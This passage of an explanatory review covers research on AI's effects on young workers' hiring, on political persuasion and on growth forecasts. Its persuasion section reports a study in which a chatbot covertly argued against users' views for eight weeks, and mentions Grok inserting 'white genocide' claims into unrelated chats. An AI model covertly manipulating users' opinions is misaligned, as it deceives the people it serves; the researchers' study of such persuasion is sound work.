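The index measures capability in early 2023, not use. By its scores, language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Anthropic found that work-related use of Claude covered only 33%. Authorising drug refills gets the highest possible score, yet Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* found that managers are also highly exposed but use AI relatively little.

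A low score is more informative, because people rarely use AI for tasks that the index doesn't rate as feasible. About 97% of Claude use was for tasks rated as feasible.

Exposure is an even weaker guide to job losses. If a task takes half as long, customers may buy more of it, as they did with medical scans. A job may also survive because AI cannot do one of its tasks.

Some researchers add chatbot logs to improve the index, but the logs reflect the chatbot's customer base as well as the occupations. Computer and mathematical workers make up 3.4% of US employment but produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) estimated the link between exposure and employment several times, changing only the logs. The estimate changed sign when they replaced Anthropic's consumer data with its business data.

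### Five studies

The most detailed US evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found a similar pattern in government employment records, which show workers' industries but not their occupations.

The main challenge comes from *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), which concludes that remote work explains the decline better than AI does. The paper analyses 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

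Unlike exposure studies, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses data on which workers and workplaces used chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines whether more new American graduates were out of work.

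| Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US payrolls to June 2026 | Ages 22–25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and in the other three | Employment 19% lower than if it had kept pace |
| US government records, ten quarters after ChatGPT's release | Ages 22–24 in the most exposed fifth of industry-state groups and in less exposed ones | Employment fell 12% in the most exposed and was stable elsewhere |
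| Hires in four countries to 2025 | Occupations two standard deviations apart in AI exposure | Junior share of hires about 5 points lower, but often no detectable effect after adjusting for remote work |
| Danish records to December 2024 | Chatbot users and similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT | No effect on earnings or hours; average effects above 2% ruled out |
| US household survey to August 2026 | Graduates aged 22–25 in summer 2026 and in earlier summers | No significant rise in unemployment |

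The 19% in the first row is the fall in young people's employment in the more exposed occupations relative to the others, not the share who lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the others. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. Their measure of the gap among young workers was 15% in July 2025.

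This gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell, by at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. A Dallas Fed study of household survey data supports this. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* summarises the study as showing a decline in people moving straight into work from outside the workforce.

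This could explain why unemployment has not risen. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, which excludes graduates who have not started looking. Fairlie and Wu added graduates who said they wanted a job but were not searching. Including them raised the measured unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase in summer 2026. Some young people may have found work in less exposed occupations instead.

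The 19% is also not a national estimate. ADP's customers in the sample are larger than typical US firms. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP data. It fell only 2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that gap could be chance. The gaps in the two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration.

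### Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. According to a Brookings review, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job adverts in occupations exposed to AI began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and thought interest rates fitted the timing better than ChatGPT did.

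Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* and tested this and other explanations in their August revision. They compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then adjusted for other differences between them. A positive gap in the table means that young people's employment grew less in the most exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Gap, November 2022 to June 2026 (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval |
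|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 10.8 to 25.0 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 9.8 to 25.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 6.2 to 24.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | −1.3 to 19.5 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3.2 to 19.2 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, because the occupations most sensitive to rates include construction jobs with little exposure to AI. The gap also kept growing long after rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms. However, they measured sensitivity using rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected goods-producing industries, so they may have underestimated the effect of rates on office jobs. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025.

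The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains an earlier part of the decline. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018–2019. This relative employment has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the boom and had occurred by November 2022, which leaves about 17 points to explain.

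Education is a harder problem for the AI explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap and leaves an estimate compatible with no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since chatbots are good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. But it may also correctly remove the effect of something else that happened to graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, and their data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

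### Remote work and the timing of the decline

Occupations that people can do from home also tend to be more exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean identical rankings). A study that measures only AI exposure can therefore mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

Remote work could reduce junior hiring because beginners are harder to supervise and teach at a distance. Lambert and Schindler found that AI exposure and suitability for remote work, taken separately, predicted similar falls in the junior share of hires. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared. They also found that firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

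The timing also supports them. The economist David Deming notes that the relative decline in junior hiring started in early 2022 (*Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, on his blog Forked Lightning). According to Fortune (2026), the junior share of hires is now about 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could with ADP data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share. They also found a gap among jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler relied on online profiles and job adverts. The two causes overlap so much that modest differences in measurement can change which one seems to matter.

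The effects of remote work and AI may also be linked. Deming argues that the pandemic separated routine junior tasks from the rest of office work and put them into machine-readable form. If so, adjusting for remote work also removes some of AI's effect.

The best evidence that AI itself caused the declines comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell most steeply in occupations where Claude's users hand over whole tasks, and did not show the same decline where users mostly work with Claude on a task. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this difference. The classification comes from chatbot logs, which have the problem Yin and Ogut describe, but the result also holds in later logs that include business use.

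The Danish evidence is the most direct test of replacement, and it counts against it. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce young people's employment more than others did. About 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. The records stop in December 2024, when AI agents were much weaker. The comparison between workplaces is also imperfect because about 40% of workers had used chatbots even at workplaces that did not encourage it.

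### What national totals can show

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That rules out mass unemployment from AI, but not the gap among young workers. People aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of workers in the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. If everyone in the 19% shortfall were out of work, they would make up at most about 1.1% of the workforce (0.1 × 0.57 × 0.19). The true addition to unemployment would be smaller, because some of them have other jobs or are studying.

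*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers have recently laid off or dismissed roughly 1.7 million people a month. The count relies on the reasons companies gave, and Brookings notes that a chief executive would rather credit AI for a layoff than admit to having hired too many people, which would make the count too high. The count also leaves out layoffs that companies did not explain and any reduction in hiring.

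A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US tries to count missing hires. The report found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, and attributed the gap to people who were never hired, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

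The fall of 700,000 is a change in recorded employment, but the estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends heavily on the assumed trend. Starting from 60 million white-collar jobs, for example, growth of 1.25% a year would produce almost a million more jobs after six years than growth of 1%. The estimate also doesn't show what caused the gap, and the report names AI only as a possible cause.

### Hiring less because of what AI may do

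Employers can reduce hiring without using AI at all. Lambert and Schindler explain that firms hire beginners partly for what they will produce once they have learned the job. A beginner's value therefore depends on what the employer expects to happen in later years.

Suppose a beginner costs a firm $20,000 more than she produces in her first year, then produces $15,000 more than she costs in each of the next three. Hiring her gains the firm $25,000. But suppose the employer thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will do her work from the second year onwards. The expected later gain falls to 0.4 × $45,000 = $18,000, which is less than the $20,000 first-year loss. The firm does not hire her, even though AI has done none of her work and may never be able to.

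Employers can also postpone hiring and change their minds next year, but if they dismiss experienced staff, they lose what those people know. Expectations about AI should therefore reduce hiring before they cause layoffs. The American data fit this pattern, but an ordinary slowdown would also produce it.

If employers hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to replace them, that could help explain two puzzling results. Tucker found that hiring of young workers fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. In Denmark, young people's employment in exposed occupations fell whether or not the employer had adopted chatbots. Comparing adopters with other firms would miss the effect if employers in both groups shared the expectation. However, remote work could also explain the Danish result, and there is little direct evidence on employers'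 motives. Executives expect AI to reduce employment slightly over the next three years, but that does not show that they have already acted on the expectation.

The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, says that until December 2025 AI "was not actually good enough to do any of the jobs" that firms were cutting. He thinks companies used AI as an excuse. Some may instead have cut jobs because they expected better models, and the employment figures would look the same in either case.

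### Students who act on forecasts

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. By comparison, Goldman's count over three and a half years amounts to about one worker in 800.

Such fears may already have changed what students choose to study. US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, although total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports these figures from the National Student Clearinghouse. Enrolment in the subject has fallen 18% in two years, which implies that the decline sped up from roughly 7% in the first year.

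Press reports blame the fall in enrolment on AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work around 2030, so she needs a forecast of the job market. She may base it on how well AI writes code, or on how hard last year's graduates found it to get hired, whatever the reason. Enrolment figures don't include students' reasons. Graduate enrolment fell even more, by 27% in two years, but many graduate students come from abroad, so visa rules may have contributed.

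If students avoid programming because they expect AI to replace programmers, AI has changed their education and careers before replacing anyone. This departs from the usual order, in which capability leads to adoption, then value, then social effects. The effect may also persist even if the forecast proves wrong. If demand for programmers recovers, employers will face a shortage like the one radiology would have had if training programmes had taken Hinton's advice.

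A forecast can also produce some of the evidence that seems to confirm it. If employers hire fewer junior programmers because they believe AI will replace them, the drop in employment looks as if AI has already replaced them to anyone who sees only the employment totals.

### Telling expectation from replacement

Tracking what happens to beginners' work would help to distinguish the two explanations. If AI has replaced beginners, firms should still get the same routine reports and code, and their records should show that AI produced them. If employers are only waiting, experienced staff must do the extra work or it will go undone.

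Researchers could also ask employers every few months how much they use AI and what they expect from it, then track their hiring. If expectations affect hiring, firms that expect more from AI should hire fewer beginners than firms that use it just as much but expect less. Researchers cannot run this test with the current ADP data, because the firms are anonymous and cannot be matched to outside information about AI use.

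A disappointing year for AI would be another test, because employers who had only paused hiring to see what AI could do would start again, while those who had successfully given the work to AI would have little reason to.

Within a few years, fewer young people may work as programmers simply because fewer have studied computer science, and researchers comparing jobs by AI exposure could mistake this for replacement by AI. To distinguish the two, they will also need to look at pay, because a shortage of graduates should raise starting salaries, while weaker demand should hold them down. So far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues have found no clear relationship between AI exposure and young recruits' starting pay, though salaries often adjust slowly and the data exclude bonuses and shares.

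## Political persuasion: strong effects in experiments, weak signs in elections

Political persuasion is easier to study than AI's effect on hiring, because researchers can randomly choose who talks to a persuasive chatbot. Economists cannot randomly choose which employers get AI, so they struggle to separate its effect on hiring from the effects of remote work and interest rates. The persuasion experiments show large effects on opinion right after a conversation. So far, there is no good evidence that AI persuasion has changed the result of a major election.

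### Warnings about 2024 and the elections that followed

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that one of his greatest concerns was AI's ability to manipulate people, including through one-on-one disinformation, with an election due the next year. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. Daniel Kokotajlo had made predictions about AI propaganda in 2021. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election", in which deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and fabricated evidence of fraud might flood voters. Most of these warnings didn't include probabilities, so they are hard to score.

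Reviews of the 2024 elections found much less harm from AI than warnings had suggested. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the US result, but it had little data on how voters had responded.

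The 2024 election was a weak test of AI persuasion because American campaigns hardly used AI in their advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project identified only about $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in that cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Spending on such ads for the 2026 midterms was $187 million, and Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of them, as Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

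Republicans then lost races up and down the ballot. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. Javaid (2026) reported on the results for the broadcaster NPR under the title *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The results are evidence against a very large effect. But an ad that gained a candidate one point would look like a failure if he lost by five, and nobody knows how these candidates would have done without the ads. AI-generated videos are also still ordinary one-way advertisements, so the midterms provide little evidence about how well a chatbot could persuade voters in conversation.

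### AI against debaters and canvassers

The most demanding test of AI's persuasive ability is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and rated their agreement again. They did not know which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

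The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They competed for a top prize of £1,000. Of these debaters, 43 later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

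| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI shifted opinion by about 13 points, and no individual human had an estimated effect as large. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

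In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. A gift of up to £1 is too small a sacrifice to test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion.

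AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it went from making about 37 checkable claims per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell them apart.

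Chatbots can also change how people feel about candidates. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the average effect of the political ads researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland the shifts averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) likewise found that recent models outperformed standard campaign ads (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

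### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these participants had agreed to a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters, mostly in California and Florida, who first used it for four weeks. Then, for eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They instructed it to mention the policy at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally, such as in a discussion of jobs or taxes.

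The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
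| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Velez and colleagues stress how rarely the chatbot had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, even though they had chosen the topic because it relates to many everyday questions. After five weeks, the chatbot had reached only a third of its targets. They then added suggested conversation topics and an economics news story to the service, and by the end it had reached 60%.

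Limited reach accounts for only a factor of about two in the tenfold difference, and a weaker effect on the people reached accounts for a factor of about five. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51, as in the tutoring trials, gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people who heard it because of the experiment, or a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

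The effect was weaker partly because the chatbot's remarks were brief. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably mattered too. Participants gave their opinion minutes after the open conversation, but some had last heard the covert argument weeks earlier, so the contrast between 1 point and 21 is partly between an older message and a recent one. Among participants whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to make the argument in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing it was 0.14, twice as large. This subgroup was not random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

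Covert persuasion also made participants more likely to call the service biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation in each case. But they did not trust it measurably less, or use it less during the experiment.

### From a conversation to an election result

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), separates persuasion into two steps, in which a voter receives a message and then accepts it. Most experiments guarantee that participants receive the message. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). But only 8% said they had used one for information about the 2026 election, according to Bode and Groome's *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*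 (2026). Most political questions people ask chatbots are factual, such as when the election is. In the last week of September, conversations about elections or voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation about 0.01%.

AI reaches more people when they don't have to ask it about politics. In a survey cited by Xinhua, about two in five respondents had got election details from an AI summary in search results. But people look at a summary for only a few seconds, and AI was most persuasive when they read long messages for a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would read for that long without being paid.

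Voters in a campaign also hear from the other side, which may have an equally persuasive AI, whereas participants in an experiment hear from only one side. In 2018, Kalla and the political scientist David Broockman analyzed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. AI would give one side a lasting advantage mainly if that side had better access to it, or if an AI company decided which positions its models would produce arguments for.

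The effects of persuasion also fade. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues had the chatbot promote a positive view of social media, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

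Finally, a changed opinion affects an election only if it changes a vote. Someone who comes to support a party's housing policy may still vote against the party because of immigration, or not vote at all. Even a changed vote is unlikely to affect the result in a district where one party always wins.

### How large the effect on a vote could be

A referendum on basic income is the simplest case, because the opinion and the vote concern the same question. Suppose a campaign gets 8% of voters to have one open conversation with its chatbot, the conversation shifts support among them by 21 percentage points, and 60% of that shift remains on voting day three weeks later. The shift in the whole electorate is then

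0.08 × 21 × 0.6 = 1.0 percentage point.

If the conversations took place ten months earlier and only 15% of the effect remained, the shift would be 0.25 points. If the campaign reached half of all voters three weeks before the vote, the shift would be 6.3 points. Reach therefore matters as much as persuasiveness and has much more room to grow.

The 8% assumption is generous because it counts everyone who looked up election information as willing to argue about policy with a campaign's chatbot. In an election between candidates, each conversation should also have an effect much smaller than 21 points. If conversations changed 4 votes in 100, the same reach and persistence would produce a shift of 0.2 points, not counting any response from the other side.

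A shift of 0.2 points can still decide an election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. But a campaign cannot know in advance which election will be that close, so it cannot rely on small effects to control the result.

### Effects that could escape these studies

Election results and opinion polls would not reveal effects of this size, so the reviews of 2024 could not have ruled them out. The covert experiment does not rule them out either, because its 95% interval for the shift in support extends to 3.7 points, enough to reverse many close results. Velez and colleagues deliberately gave the model a restrained instruction and did not train it to be more persuasive. Their participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. On the other hand, opinions on basic income are probably easier to change than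 opinions on abortion or a presidential candidate.

AI may also influence voters who never talk to a chatbot. Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped an Iranian operation that had tried to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets, some of which published them. Nobody has measured whether these stories changed readers' minds, and similar operations may have gone undetected.

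Randomized experiments are also bad at detecting effects on a whole society. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts worry voters will start to doubt real evidence. If deepfakes make everyone less willing to believe a genuine recording of a politician, the treatment and control groups will both be more doubtful, and comparing them will show no difference. Researchers would have to track trust over many years and separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects trust.

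These are good reasons not to conclude that AI has no effect on elections, but they are not evidence of a large effect. Some kinds of manipulation are also easy to catch. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed almost immediately. Subtler persuasion also has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can look for it by regularly asking the same questions, though they might miss a campaign aimed only at particular users.

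### Companionship, an effect few people forecast

While researchers were looking for signs of manipulation, many people began to treat chatbots as friends. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this surprised most observers.

A company that wants to persuade voters has to reach them, hold their attention and avoid annoying them. A companion chatbot has none of these problems, because its users start the conversation and come back when they want more. Forecasters who focused on how powerful people might use AI would have had little reason to consider what ordinary users might want from it.

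People who use chatbots heavily tend to report more loneliness, a correlation with at least three possible explanations. Time with a chatbot may replace time with people, lonely people may be more likely to try a chatbot, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both. A long randomized trial of AI companions could help separate these explanations.

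## Growth forecasts under rapid AI progress

No randomized trial can measure the effect of far more capable AI on economic growth, so economists have to rely on judgement and models. Their forecasts range from almost no effect to US growth of 15% a year by 2030, compared with about 2.4% a year recently. The range reflects different assumptions about both what AI will be able to do and how an economy would respond.

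In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about capability and economic outcomes separately. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the general public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and about 3% of the invited experts finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often based in Europe than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to the underrepresented groups.

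### Forecasts with and without rapid progress

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. With moderate progress, it can handle almost all five-day software jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The descriptions don't specify how many people use AI.

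On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6% and the public 18.1%. After these forecasts, METR's time horizon reached 27 hours in November 2026, which is more than three working days. This suggests that AI has already passed the slow scenario's standard for coding, though not necessarily for robots.

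The table shows each group's median forecasts for the United States. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6% in early 2025.

| Group | Annual growth 2025–2029: overall / if rapid | Annual growth 2045–2049: overall / if rapid | Participation in 2050: overall / if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
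| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

The abstract of Karger and colleagues' paper gives growth of about 4% under rapid progress, but that figure pools economists with the other experts. The economists' median was 3.5%, about as fast as US growth in the 1990s. That is a percentage point above their overall forecast, and sustained over decades, the difference would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050. The economists were very unsure, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7%.

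The economists' overall forecast is close to the historical trend mainly because they think even rapid progress would add little to growth. Their median forecasts for 2025–2029 are 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.5%.

If the chance of rapid progress doubled to 28% and the other two shrank in proportion, the result would be 2.6%.

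Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would mean about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050. They compare labor force participation of 55.0% under rapid progress with 59.2% under slow progress, multiply the 4.2-point gap by 270 million adults, and round down. The estimate is rough because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

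### Disagreement about AI and about the economy

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about future growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance (spread) of economists' growth forecasts into its sources. For 2025–2029, about 84% of the variance came from individual economists' own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounted for 0.3%. By this measure, about 98% of the disagreement between economists is about growth at a given level of capability.

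That result depends on how little the economists expect rapid progress to raise growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a 6.7% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, a 13-point disagreement about its probability changes expected growth by 0.13 points. If it adds 13 points, the same disagreement changes expected growth by 1.7 points. Someone who expects AI to cause explosive growth can therefore reasonably think the timing of AI progress matters most.

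The 16.1% also includes disagreements that have little to do with AI, such as how immigration or trade wars will affect growth. And the scenarios combine so many abilities that two economists who both imagined rapid progress may have had different systems in mind. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics.

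The problem is worse for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Bayesian Investor's *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by one of the survey's superforecasters, is an example. In a related survey, the blogger gave rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. He expected machines to replace most human labour during the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid, so his forecast depended little on the scenario and very heavily on how capable he thought AI would eventually become. He also doubts that anyone can separate capability from diffusion more than ten years ahead, since AI might start new companies rather than spread through existing ones.

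Another survey gives some support to Karger and colleagues. Its panel, which responded in February 2026, thought rapid progress was more likely than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but made much the same economic forecasts.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Researchers can use a model to calculate growth from assumptions about AI instead of asking people for growth rates. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) do this in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written for the Anthropic Institute, a research body at the AI company Anthropic. They present three scenarios for January 2030 but do not assign them probabilities.

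| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of all work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in the cost of work done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker's effort | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
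| **Results** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The scenarios all start from an estimate that AI did about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. Over the following three and a half years, that share triples in the modest scenario and rises more than twentyfold in the extreme one. In every scenario, AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and robots do not improve quickly.

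### From cheaper tasks to national productivity

The calculation is based on Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. When a good or service becomes slightly cheaper to produce, national productivity rises by that item's share of the economy multiplied by the percentage fall in its production cost. For example, if an economy spends 2% of its income on haircuts and they become 10% cheaper to produce, productivity rises by 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%.

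For the substantial scenario, Korinek and colleagues multiply labour's share of the economy, the share of work AI affects, the share of that work done with AI, and the saving on it:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%.

The 0.45 is the saving in logarithms, which corresponds to a task that used to cost $100 and now costs $64.

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* is the best-known use of this method. Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of work by value. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Early experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of labour costs on a task, which came to 14.4% of total costs. His estimate was therefore

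0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

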